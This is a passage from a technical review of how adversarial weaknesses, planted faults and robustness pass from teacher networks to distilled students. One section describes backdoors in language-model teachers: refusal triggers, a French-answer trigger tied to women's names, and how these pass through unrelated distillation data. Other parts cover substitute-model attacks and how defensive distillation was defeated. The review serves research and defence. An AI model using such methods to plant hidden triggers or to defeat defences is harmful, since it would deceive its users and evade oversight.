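| IPGuard | 0.999 | 0.559 | 0.461 |

At 0.756, catching 80% of the distilled students meant wrongly flagging 22% of the independent models. On CIFAR-100, ordinary mistakes identified students almost as well as the best adversarial images did, so the methods may be detecting a student's general resemblance to its teacher on that dataset, and adversarial weakness is only one part of that resemblance.

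Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IrisFP*, did better by placing images near the point where all the teacher's decision regions meet. They grouped the images in fives and kept the groups that best separated nine local copies, three of them distilled, from nine local independent models. On distilled students of a ResNet-18, these groups gave an AUC of 0.927 on CIFAR-100 and 0.853 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. Across all the kinds of copy tested on CIFAR-100, the AUC rose from 0.792 when the search compared one local model of each type to 0.918 when it compared twelve.

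Neither team reran conferrable examples, so nobody knows how well the method, which scored perfectly in 2019, would do on these larger and more varied sets of models. Geng and colleagues say that it often produces false positives, which is plausible given how often new independent models matched the original fingerprint. A dishonest owner could also cause false positives on purpose. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* that an accuser can make independent models look stolen by submitting highly transferable adversarial examples as a fingerprint. This worked against all five ownership tests they attacked, including the one by Lukas and colleagues. A match is therefore evidence of inheritance only if someone has checked that independent models do not match too.

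*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) tested the same student language model before and after distillation. It distilled Mistral-7B into a Llama-2-7B student using only the teacher's chosen answers to 2,472 ordinary multiple-choice questions. The AUC of the paper's ownership fingerprint rose from 0.31 to 0.88, while the student's agreement with the teacher rose from 49% to 68%. Of three rival fingerprints tested on the same student, one stayed at chance level, one kept no signal that transferred, and one scored lower after distillation. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that methods for detecting distillation more often rely on a watermark that the owner plants in the teacher beforehand.

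### Attacking a teacher through its student

An attacker who can only query a teacher can exploit weaknesses it shares with a student by using the student to find images that fool the teacher. Papernot and colleagues described the standard method in 2017. The attacker labels a small set of images by querying the teacher and trains a substitute model, the student, on them. For each image, the attacker then makes a copy shifted a small step in the direction that most changes the student's score for the teacher's answer. The attacker queries the teacher on these new images, adds them to the set, which doubles its size, and repeats the process.

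In substitute training, unlike in distillation on clean inputs, the student also learns the teacher's outputs at points close to the original images, which limits how much the two networks can differ there. *Model Mimic Attack* proves a guarantee based on this idea.

The attacker wants to change the teacher's answer on one image x. In round i, the attacker trains a student S_i until it gives the teacher's class at every point queried so far and matches each of the teacher's probabilities to within ε/4 (ε here is a tolerance, not the perturbation budget). The attacker then runs PGD on the student near x to find an adversarial example x_i. If the teacher gives the same wrong answer on x_i, the attack has succeeded. If not, the attacker adds x_i and the teacher's probabilities for it to the training data and starts the next round.

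The theorem assumes that every student has an adversarial example within the allowed distance of x. It also assumes that the gap between student and teacher, S_i − T, never has a slope greater than some fixed β in that region, in any round. All the points x_i lie in one bounded region, so they cannot stay far apart forever. In some round N, the new point must fall within ε/(4β) of an earlier point z. Student N has trained on z, so

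$$|S_N(x_N) - T(x_N)| \;\le\; |S_N(z) - T(z)| + \beta\,\|x_N - z\| \;<\; \frac{\varepsilon}{4} + \frac{\varepsilon}{4} = \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

for each class. (This is slightly tighter than the paper's own chain of inequalities.) If the student's wrong class leads its runner-up by more than ε, the teacher must choose the same wrong class.

Ordinary networks meet some of these assumptions better than others:

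- PGD nearly always finds an adversarial example for a network without a defence. This assumption carries much of the weight, though. If the teacher has no adversarial example near x, the conclusion is false, so at least one assumption must fail. The theorem therefore cannot be used to break a robust teacher.
- A student can fit a few dozen points almost exactly, though not always a large training set.
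- Any single trained network has a finite steepest slope over a small region. Nothing guarantees one limit for an endless series of students, since each has to fit more points in the same small space and may become steeper to do so.
- The student's lead must not shrink towards zero over the rounds, because the attacker has to choose ε before training starts. The paper sets ε only at the end of the proof, so this is really an extra assumption.
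- The teacher must return its probabilities. The authors say that the proof does not carry over to a teacher that returns only its top answer.

The guarantee also gives no useful bound on speed. If ε/(4β) is half the radius of the allowed region, then for a CIFAR-10 image that region can hold more than 10^900 points, all at least ε/(4β) apart from each other.

The attack needed an average of 32.8 queries to first fool a ResNet50 with 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when it used a small convolutional student and started from ten random images. Square Attack needed 368. These averages count only successful attacks, and the method never succeeded within its limit on rounds when it started with five images and added five per round. Larger students needed far more queries, up to 4,160 for a ResNet34.

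The retraining that the proof relies on contributed little in these runs. After the first round, 66% of the student's adversarial images fooled the teacher, and after the tenth, 68% did. A student that has seen about ten images cannot have copied much of its teacher, so most of this success probably comes from weaknesses that many networks share. The large perturbation budget, 0.05 or about 13/255, may also have helped. Running the same attack with an independent student would have shown how much of the success depended on copying the teacher, but the experiment did not include one.

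### Students with several teachers

*Teach Me to Trick* distilled a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet into ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10, then tested whether attacks on these models also fooled a separate GoogLeNet. One student switched teachers every four passes through the data, and another matched both at once. The table gives the share of the 10,000 test images that fooled GoogLeNet after an attack on each model, and the time PGD took to make the adversarial images.

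| Model attacked | FGSM | PGD | PGD time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 teacher | 78% | 93% | 70 |
| DenseNet teacher | 76% | 91% | 140 |
| Both teachers, averaged | 77% | 96% | 201 |
| Student that switched teachers | 86% | 95% | 33 |
| Student that matched both at once | 83% | 93% | 32 |

With a single FGSM step, attacks computed on the student that switched teachers fooled GoogLeNet almost as often as attacks computed on GoogLeNet itself, which succeeded on 88% of the images. In a plot of the decision boundaries around one image, the student's boundaries nearly matched GoogLeNet's within a few pixel levels of the image but not farther out. That would explain why the student's advantage disappears with PGD, though one image is weak evidence.

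The distortion averaged about 24.5 levels out of 255, roughly three times the common budget of 8/255. Most attacks on undefended networks work at that size, so it is hard for one method to do much better than the others. The authors also chose which students to show in the main results by how well the students' attacks transferred to GoogLeNet. When the student that switched teachers was retrained with the same distillation settings but a lower learning rate, it reached 88% with PGD instead of 95%.

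The study has no ResNet-18 trained on labels alone, so it cannot show how much of the transfer came from the teachers. One indirect sign that distillation matters is that the PGD success rate fell from 95% to 85% for the student that switched teachers when the temperature was raised from 1 to 5, with the architecture, teachers and data unchanged. The student's accuracy on clean images barely changed, from 87% to 88%, so the softened outputs evidently changed where its weaknesses lay.

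## Faults planted in language-model teachers

An adversarial example exploits an accidental weakness, which an attacker has to search for. Researchers can also train a teacher to make a particular mistake, either all the time or only when a chosen trigger appears in the input (a backdoor). Inheritance is then easier to measure, because they know which wrong output to look for and how often the teacher produces it. A network trained without that teacher should hardly ever produce it. However, the teacher learned the fault from many examples, so it may pass to a student more easily than an accidental weakness would.

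Most of these experiments use language models, which predict the next token (a letter, a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Each prediction is therefore a classification problem, and the distillation loss applies to every one. A student can learn to match the teacher's full probability distribution over tokens, or it can train on text the teacher has written, which shows only the token the teacher picked at each position.

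### How much students copy ordinary mistakes

Teachers also make mistakes that nobody planted. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 4,189 models on images, audio and text to find out how much of a student's behaviour comes from its teacher. In the main experiments, the student had the teacher's architecture and started from the same random weights, so it could have copied the teacher exactly. They used a temperature of 1 and set α, the teacher's weight in the distillation loss, to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

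They compared these students with two controls. One started from the same weights but trained on the labels alone, with the data in a different order. The other kept the distillation loss but replaced the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class, which softens the labels without adding information about the teacher. Students in this second control were often the most accurate, so better accuracy after distillation doesn't prove that a student inherited anything from its teacher.

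To see what did come from it, they split the test set into inputs the teacher gets right and inputs it gets wrong. On each part they measured how often a network gives the teacher's answer, and subtracted the control's rate from the student's:

$$\Delta_{\text{right}} = A_{\text{right}}(S,T) - A_{\text{right}}(C,T), \qquad \Delta_{\text{wrong}} = A_{\text{wrong}}(S,T) - A_{\text{wrong}}(C,T)$$

Here A is the rate of agreement with the teacher T, S is the student and C is the control.

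Suppose a teacher gets 600 of 1,000 inputs right. The control matches the teacher's answer on 510 of those 600 (85%) and on 240 of the other 400 (60%). The student matches it on 522 (87%) and 280 (70%), so Δ_right is 2 percentage points and Δ_wrong is 10.

Those gains are close to the ones that Mason-Williams and colleagues found with Nano-GPT, a small language model trained to predict Shakespeare's text letter by letter. Agreement with the teacher rose by up to 10 points where the teacher was wrong and by just over 2 where it was right. They conclude that distillation favours the teacher's errors. That is true of the raw gains, but they don't account for how far agreement could have risen in each case. In the example, the student closed 2 of the 15 points that separated the control from full agreement on right answers, and 10 of the 40 on wrong ones, which reduces the difference from fivefold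 to less than twofold.

A student can also copy more of its teacher's errors without making more errors overall. With a teacher weight of 0.9, the distilled Nano-GPT students were 58.1% accurate, against 57.4% for the control. Copying a teacher's error doesn't lower accuracy when the student would have been wrong anyway.

The gradient of the loss shows when errors can pass on. At temperature 1, its value for the student's logit of class k is

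$$p^S_k - \big[(1-\alpha)\,y_k + \alpha\,p^T_k\big]$$

where p is a network's probability for the class, and y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. The gradient is zero when the student's probability equals the bracket, so the student is learning a mixture of the label and the teacher's answer. If the teacher fits every training label perfectly, the bracket is just the label and distillation becomes ordinary training.

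This agrees with their results on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. With a ResNet50 teacher that had 99.98% training accuracy, the student's agreement with the teacher's errors rose by only about 0.2 points. When they trained the teacher on randomly altered images, its training accuracy fell to 84%, its test accuracy rose, and the student's agreement with its errors rose by about 12 points.

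A higher temperature weakened the effect. For a student with half of Nano-GPT's internal width, the largest gain in agreement on errors fell from 6.3 points at temperature 1 to 2.2 at temperature 4. The loss printed in the paper omits the usual τ² factor, so the teacher's weaker influence on training may explain part of the drop.

### A teacher that writes "tha"

Mason-Williams and colleagues then replaced every "the" in the Shakespeare text with "tha", trained Nano-GPT teachers on the result, and distilled students whose own labels had the correct spelling. The table shows how many times each network completed "th" as "tha" on unaltered test text, averaged over ten students for each of three teachers.

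| Teacher | Control, labels only | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.9 | Teacher itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 106 | 106 | 199 | 436 | 454 |
| Second | 111 | 116 | 237 | 518 | 534 |
| Third | 112 | 116 | 242 | 519 | 513 |

The controls' count is above zero, presumably because "that" and "than" also begin with "tha". Students copied about 1% or less of the teacher's "tha"s above this baseline at a weight of 0.1, roughly 30% at 0.5, and 95% or more at 0.9. Uniform targets barely changed the count.

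The mixture formula explains why the error appears so abruptly. Suppose the teacher gives "a" a probability of 90% and "e" 5% after "th", while the label is "e". With a weight of 0.1 on the teacher, the student's targets are 9% for "a" and 90.5% for "e". At 0.5 they are 45% and 52.5%, and at 0.9 they are 81% and 14.5%. The most likely letter changes at a weight of about 0.54. A student trained mostly on correct labels can therefore learn a good deal about its teacher's error while its top answer stays correct.

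This inheritance is much more complete than the 4 to 17.5 extra points of fooling rate in convolutional image students. The conditions also favoured inheritance far more, since the teacher made its error on a common word and the student saw the teacher's probabilities for that word thousands of times.

### Triggers and benchmark answers

A backdoor is harder to pass on if the trigger never appears during distillation. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, using teachers built from two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B. They trained some teachers to refuse any request containing a trigger, which was a rare word, a five-digit number or a combination of three common words. They trained others on multiple-choice benchmarks.

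Each teacher then taught a student that started from the same model as the teacher and a smaller student from the same family. The students trained on either 3,000 number sequences or 3,000 answers to ordinary questions from the Dolly dataset. They learned either from the teacher's text or from the teacher's probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position in that text. This table shows how often the students refused when the three-word trigger appeared. The teachers refused 99% to 100% of the time.

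| Student | Before distillation | Numbers, text | Dolly, text | Numbers, distributions | Dolly, distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 0.5% | 3% | 9% | 69% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.5% | 19% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 2% | 1.5% | 2% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 2% | 0% | 2.5% | 56.5% |

Students trained on sampled text inherited essentially none of the planted fault, while those trained on the teacher's distributions on Dolly inherited much of it. Text records one choice at each position, so an unlikely choice seldom appears. If a teacher has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an ordinary answer with a refusal, 3,000 sampled answers will contain about three refusals. With distributions, the student is trained on that small probability in all 3,000 answers. The three trigger words were also common in the Dolly material, so the student could learn the teacher's response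 to each one separately. With the rarer triggers, the same students refused 6.5% to 46% of the time.

No student repeated the teacher's refusal sentence word for word, so Mansurov and colleagues used another language model to identify refusals. Its labels matched human labels on 98% of a sample of 50. Some students refused by explaining that the trigger made no sense in the request. Without tests on other odd insertions, it is hard to know whether these students had learned the trigger or had become more likely to refuse any garbled request. Most conditions also had only one training run.

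The results for benchmark knowledge are not very convincing. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, the teachers had trained on the test questions and scored 57% and 65%. Their students started at 26%, where guessing gives 25%, and gained 1.9 to 4.8 points on average. The test has only 198 questions, so 4.8 points is about ten questions, and the standard error of a single score is about 3 points. In a control on Qwen3-0.6B, a student trained on number sequences from a teacher that had never trained on the benchmark gained 2 points. With number sequences from the benchmark-trained teacher, the gain was two or three questions larger.

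ARC-Challenge, a larger set of school science questions, gives better evidence. The teachers trained on separate questions, and the 0.6B student's score rose from 50% to between 55.5% and 57.3%. Students of the clean teacher scored between 47.4% and 52.0%. The Gemma students' scores hardly changed, which Mansurov and colleagues attribute to high starting scores. A simpler explanation is that the Gemma teacher had no gain to pass on, because its own score fell slightly after benchmark training, from 89.4% to 88.6%.

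The Qwen student may have learned more about how to answer multiple-choice questions than about science. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) saw this happen with a different task in *Beyond Owls*. They trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, then distilled students on unrelated text with all the digits removed. A student trained only on sampled text answered every question in the right format, as four whole numbers, but its predictions explained none of the variation in the outputs. A student trained on the teacher's output distributions explained 38% of the variation, compared with 92% for the teacher.

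### Did the student inherit the fault or learn it from the data?

When the distillation data does contain the trigger, a student can learn the fault directly from those examples. To separate this from inheritance, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, also trained students on the same prompts without a teacher. They built teachers of 3 to 4 billion parameters from Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 that gave a fixed refusal when the prompt contained a rare two-letter string. They distilled each teacher into a smaller model of the same family on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the string. They trained the students without a teacher on human answers to the ordinary prompts and the fixed refusal for those 150.

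Selectivity is the refusal rate on inputs with the trigger minus the average rate for six other two-letter strings. One group of Qwen teachers refused 96% of inputs with the trigger and 51% of inputs with one of the other strings, so their selectivity was 0.45. The table gives averages over three teachers.

| Family and trigger position | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
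| Qwen, random position | 0.45 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen, at the end | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama, random position | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Llama, at the end | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, random position | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Gemma, at the end | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The Llama students had a sharper backdoor than their teachers, but the 150 examples taught it almost as well without any teacher. Comparing only the Llama teachers and students would therefore overstate how much the students inherited. The teacher mattered when the trigger's position varied, most clearly for Gemma, and it also mattered for the Qwen student, which was the smallest.

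Even the Qwen result is only partly due to students inheriting the fault. Sumit and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's text without its probabilities, and these students closed 77% of the gap between no teacher and full distillation. Their training data differed from that of the no-teacher students only in the 2,850 ordinary answers. The researchers suggest that a small student fits its teacher's writing more easily than human writing, which leaves it more capacity to learn the few triggered examples.

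Gemma teachers that learned the trigger at the end of a request also refused 44% to 89% of inputs with the trigger in the middle. Their students refused only 10% to 14% of such inputs, as did students trained without a teacher. The students' fault worked mainly where the trigger appeared in their own training data, even though their teachers' fault worked more broadly.

When none of the 3,000 prompts contained the trigger, selectivity stayed within 0.004 of zero in every family. Rare triggers did pass on to some extent in the Dolly results above, but the difference may come partly from scoring. Sumit and colleagues counted only answers that began with the exact refusal, and by a similarly strict count every student in the Dolly study also scored zero. The two studies also used different losses, which may explain some of the difference.

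### Whether a shared starting model matters

All the self-distilled students of Mason-Williams and colleagues shared their teacher's starting weights, and there is a mathematical reason to expect that to help. Let both networks start at weights w, and let the teacher's later training move it by a small amount d. Near w, the teacher's outputs on an input x then differ from the student's by J(x)d, where J(x) is the matrix of slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)d. The overlap of that step with the teacher's own change is

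$$d^\top \big(\eta\, J(x)^\top J(x)\, d\big) = \eta\, \|J(x)\,d\|^2 \ge 0$$

so to a first approximation the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever x is. The input can have nothing to do with what the teacher learned. The argument fails if the student starts elsewhere, because the same output difference then corresponds to a different change in weights.

Cloud and colleagues gave a more general version of this argument in 2026 and found that a preference for an animal passed through number sequences only between models with a common base. Tang, Anand and Paulo have since shown, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), that a common base is not strictly necessary. They gave small Pythia language models a preference for an animal and trained students on number sequences the teachers wrote. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students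 named the animal with a higher probability than any control, with a median gain among them of 35 percentage points. When teacher and student differed in initial weights and in the order of their pretraining data, 19% did, with a median gain among them of 0.8 points.

The advantage of a teacher built from the student's own model disappeared when students learned from the teacher's full distributions on ordinary text. The preference for an animal passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and in 13 of the 30 a teacher from another model had more effect than one built from the student's own. The full distributions include the teacher's probabilities for the animal's name, so the student can learn the preference directly, without relying on shared weights. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from a version of the loss that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, transfer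 fell sharply, and almost none of the preference passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one.

A trigger can also pass from teacher to student through unrelated data, at least when both start from the same base model. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, then distilled a copy of its base model on 90,000 number sequences using the teacher's output distributions. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. When they used sampled text instead, they used 4.5 million sequences and a teacher built in a different way. The 3,000 sequences that failed to pass on a refusal trigger may therefore have been too few.

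In the refusal experiments, students that started from the teacher's own base model inherited more than smaller students did (69% against 19% for Qwen, and 85.5% against 56.5% for Gemma). Because they were also larger, the starting model may not be the cause. Weaknesses that nobody planted can also pass between model families. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that training one model on another's harmless answers made the two share more weaknesses.

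## Defensive distillation and its defeat by stronger attacks

A student can pick up weaknesses from its teacher, but researchers have also tried to use distillation to make a student harder to attack. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed defensive distillation, in which the teacher was an ordinary network with no resistance of its own. The paper reported very large gains in robustness, but within a year two other researchers had shown that almost none of these gains were real.

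### The original results

Papernot and colleagues kept the student the same size as the teacher and trained both at a high softmax temperature T. The teacher learned from the true labels. The student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every training image, recorded at T, without using the labels directly. Once trained, the student ran at temperature 1. They reasoned that the teacher's probabilities show which classes resemble each other, so a student that learns from them should fit the training images less tightly and respond more smoothly to small changes in the input.

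They tested nine-layer convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), uses gradients to choose a few input values, at most 112 per image, and changes each of them a lot. They tried to make each network classify each of 100 test images as each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 900 attempts per network. The table shows how many succeeded.

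| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| Distilled at temperature 1 | 91.0% | 92.8% |
| Distilled at temperature 5 | 24.7% | 67.0% |
| Distilled at temperature 20 | 1.3% | 18.2% |
| Distilled at temperature 100 | 0.5% | 5.1% |

Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) then reported a similar result for FGSM on MNIST. With a perturbation budget of 0.3, the attack succeeded on 88% of images against the ordinary network and on fewer than 1.5% against a student distilled at temperature 100.

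The attack worked about as well on a student distilled at temperature 1 (second row of the table) as on an undistilled network. That student copies its teacher just as a student distilled at 100 does, so the other students' protection came from the temperature.

### Why the attacks stopped working

Papernot and colleagues justified the temperature T mathematically by showing that, for fixed logits, the output probabilities change less with the input as T rises. They expected the student to keep this low sensitivity when T went back to 1, because its weights stay the same, though they said this needed further analysis.

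A network trained at temperature 100 learns logits about 100 times larger than an ordinary network's, because they must still be large enough to give a low loss after being divided by 100. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that on MNIST the absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in a student distilled at temperature 100.

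Suppose an ordinary network gives an image logits of 5, 2 and 1 for three classes, the first of which is correct. A defensively distilled network that has learned the same thing gives 500, 200 and 100.

| Network | Logits | Temperature | Probabilities | Probabilities minus label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5, 2, 1 | 1 | 93.6%, 4.7%, 1.7% | −0.064, 0.047, 0.017 |
| Distilled, in training | 500, 200, 100 | 100 | 93.6%, 4.7%, 1.7% | −0.064, 0.047, 0.017 |
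| Distilled, in use | 500, 200, 100 | 1 | 100%, 10⁻¹³⁰, 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | 0, 0, 0 |

The last column matters because the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,\nabla_x z_k$$

where z is a logit, p a probability and y the label. At temperature 100, the factor 1/T cancels the steeper logits, and the gradient is the same as in the ordinary network. At temperature 1, the wrong classes have probabilities far below the smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold, about 10⁻⁴⁵. They round to zero, the right class rounds to exactly 1, and the whole gradient is zero. FGSM then takes the sign of zero and leaves the image as it was.

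Papernot and colleagues saw that distillation made the gradients vanish and took this as a sign of a smoother network. On CIFAR-10, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images at temperature 100, compared with 8 images without distillation.

Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change which one is largest, so the decision boundary doesn't move. The bound on the input change needed to flip a decision is the margin divided by the steepest slope, and it also stays the same because both grow a hundredfold. The same adversarial examples still exist, but the attack loses the gradient signal that led to them, which is called gradient masking.

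By this reasoning, the distillation step adds nothing, because the teacher had also trained at temperature 100 and would have looked just as resistant if run at temperature 1. Ordinary distillation at a high temperature should not mask gradients in this way, because the teacher has trained at temperature 1 and the student learns to match its logits at their normal size.

A control experiment by Papernot and colleagues also fits this explanation. They trained an MNIST network on smoothed labels, which give the right class a target of 0.9 and the others a small share each, and the attack succeeded 86% of the time. They concluded that the teacher's information about similar classes protected the student. But smoothed labels at temperature 1 also leave the logits small, so masking would explain the result too.

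### Carlini and Wagner's attacks

Papernot and colleagues had written that it was unclear how an attacker who knew about the defence could use that knowledge. Carlini and Wagner's first attack did so with small changes to JSMA. They divided the logits by 100 before the softmax, which restores the second row of the example, and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. On MNIST, the attack made the distilled network assign the chosen wrong class to 96.4% of images, changing about 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% of images and needed 45 pixels. They note that the comparison is not quite fair, because they had tuned the attack to the distilled network.

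FGSM still failed on distilled networks after the same division restored the temperature, and Carlini and Wagner said they could not explain why. Rounding therefore does not fully explain FGSM's failure.

Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), replaced the loss. Their attack looks for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen wrong class t by minimising

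$$\|\delta\| + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x+\delta)_i - Z(x+\delta)_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Z stands for the logits. The first term keeps the change small. The second is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of t, and it falls to zero when the two are equal. A search finds the constant c that balances the two terms. The number κ sets how far the logit of t must exceed the others before the attack stops increasing the margin, and it is zero in the basic attack.

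This objective uses the logits directly, so a saturated softmax does not make its gradient vanish. If the target in the example is the second class, the attack must close a gap of 500 − 200 = 300, and the gradient pushes the first logit down and the second one up at full strength. Carlini and Wagner tried seven objectives on ordinary networks and found that cross-entropy, the usual choice, was the worst. Its gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ near a typical image and about ½ at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c worked along the whole path.

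They ran three versions of the attack, one for each way of measuring distance, on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. Every version succeeded on 100% of images, with or without distillation. Because they put no limit on the size of the change, the distances are more informative than the success rates. The table shows the average distances when the target was a randomly chosen wrong class, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

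| Dataset and distance | Ordinary network | Distilled at temperature 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pixels changed | 16 | 19 |
| MNIST, Euclidean distance | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, largest change to a pixel | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, pixels changed | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, largest change to a pixel | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner's conclusion that distillation added almost nothing is a little too strong for CIFAR-10, where two of the three distances nearly doubled. But the distances were tiny to begin with. A maximum pixel change of 0.023 is about 6/255, within the common budget of 8/255, so the distilled network would fail a standard test on a typical image just as the ordinary one would. With one distilled network per dataset, some of the gap may also come from chance differences in training.

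Carlini and Wagner varied the distillation temperature on MNIST from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as in the original experiments, but the average size of the perturbation their own attack needed was almost uncorrelated with temperature (correlation coefficient −0.05).

So the student gained no useful robustness, as its teacher had none to pass on. The same holds for later students of an ordinary ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, whose robust accuracy was 0.0%. If a student trained only on clean inputs appears far more robust than its teacher, the attack used to test it may have been too weak.

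### Attacks that avoid the student's gradients

An attacker can also get around masked gradients by building the adversarial examples on another network. Carlini and Wagner made such examples transfer better by raising a parameter κ, which sets how far the wrong class's logit must exceed every other class's on the network used to build the example. A κ of 20 corresponds to odds of about 500 million to one for the wrong class over any other. Images misclassified by a wide margin on one network are more likely to fool another.

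Carlini and Wagner trained two ordinary MNIST networks on separate halves of the data. The share of one network's adversarial examples that also fooled the other rose steadily with κ, the attack's confidence parameter, and came close to 100% at κ = 20. When they replaced the second network with a defensively distilled one, the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40.

The distilled network was thus harder to fool with adversarial images made against another network, but it was not necessarily more robust. It was trained with a different recipe from the source network, and Hwang and colleagues found that such a difference can by itself reduce transfer. The experiment also does not measure inheritance, because the images were made against an ordinary network rather than the student's teacher.

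*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), by several of the researchers who had proposed the defence, reached the same result with a different attack. They trained a substitute on the distilled network's labels, using the repeated-query method described earlier. FGSM failed when run directly on the distilled network, but images made by running it on the substitute fooled the distilled network whether it had been trained at temperature 5, 10 or 100. The substitute had learned to give similar answers without learning the inflated logits, because labels contain no information about their size.

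The strictest test is the Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which uses only the class a network outputs and no gradients from any network. It starts from an image that the network already gets wrong and takes small random steps towards the original image, keeping only those that leave the answer wrong. On MNIST, its final images were about 1.1 times as far from the originals for a distilled network as for an ordinary one, and on CIFAR-10 about 1.5 times as far (these are square roots of the paper's ratios of squared distances). FGSM found no adversarial examples on either distilled network. The modest gain on CIFAR-10 agrees with the one in Carlini and Wagner's table, so it is probably real for networks trained this way, but it is far less protection than the original fall in attack success from 88% to 5% suggested.

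*Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) found that defensive distillation also made text models only slightly more robust, and suggested that this was because its attack does not depend on exact gradient values.

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that attackers could evade the original method and named gradient masking as one cause. Their new version keeps both networks at temperature 1 and gives the student an extra class for suspicious inputs. They run the teacher 20 times on each training image with some of its neurons randomly switched off, and the more its outputs vary, the more probability the student is trained to give the extra class. On MNIST, the student was 97.3% accurate, against 98.4% for an ordinary network, and it resisted small perturbations. An optimisation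 attack like Carlini and Wagner's still succeeded at some settings. The teacher supplies only a measure of uncertainty, so the student no longer simply imitates the teacher.

### How AutoAttack deals with masked gradients

Other defences had weaknesses similar to those of defensive distillation. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random, or too small or too large to use. Checking each new defence by hand, as Carlini and Wagner had done, takes skill and time, and AutoAttack is an attempt to automate the check.

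Its answer to inflated logits is a different loss. Even Carlini and Wagner's objective changes with the scale of the logits, so an extreme scale could in principle mask it too. Croce and Hein therefore divide the lead of the right class y by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits:

$$-\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

In the example, this loss is −(5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = −0.75 for the ordinary network and −(500 − 200)/(500 − 100) = −0.75 for the distilled network. Scaling the logits by a constant doesn't change the loss, so the larger logits produced by training at a high temperature don't weaken an attack that uses it. One of AutoAttack's two versions of PGD uses a variant of this loss that targets particular wrong classes, and the other uses cross-entropy.

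One defended CIFAR-10 network kept 89.5% accuracy against the cross-entropy version of the attack and 0.0% against the version with the new loss. Across the 49 models without random components, the cross-entropy version fell short of the best attack by as much as 89 percentage points, while the version with the new loss always came within 12.

Some defences mask gradients in ways that changing the loss cannot fix, so AutoAttack also includes the gradient-free Square Attack. On another CIFAR-10 network, the two versions of PGD left accuracy at 40.0% and 32.3%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds, and by that measure the network's accuracy was 18.5%.

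Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test. Testing the student on adversarial examples made against the teacher, or against an independent student, is an extra check that takes little compute. If these examples fool the student more often than a direct attack does at the same perturbation budget, the direct attack is missing adversarial examples and the student's measured robust accuracy is too high.

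## Robust teachers and students trained only on clean CIFAR images

Goldblum and colleagues trained students only on clean images, with adversarially trained networks as teachers. Some students inherited most of their teacher's robustness, and others almost none.

They expected students to inherit some robustness because a classifier's outputs estimate how likely each class is for images like its training images. An ordinary teacher has never trained on attacked images, so its estimates for them are poor, and an adversarially trained teacher's should be better. But when the student trains only on clean images, those better estimates can help it only if adversarial training also changes the teacher's outputs on clean images.

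### The results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

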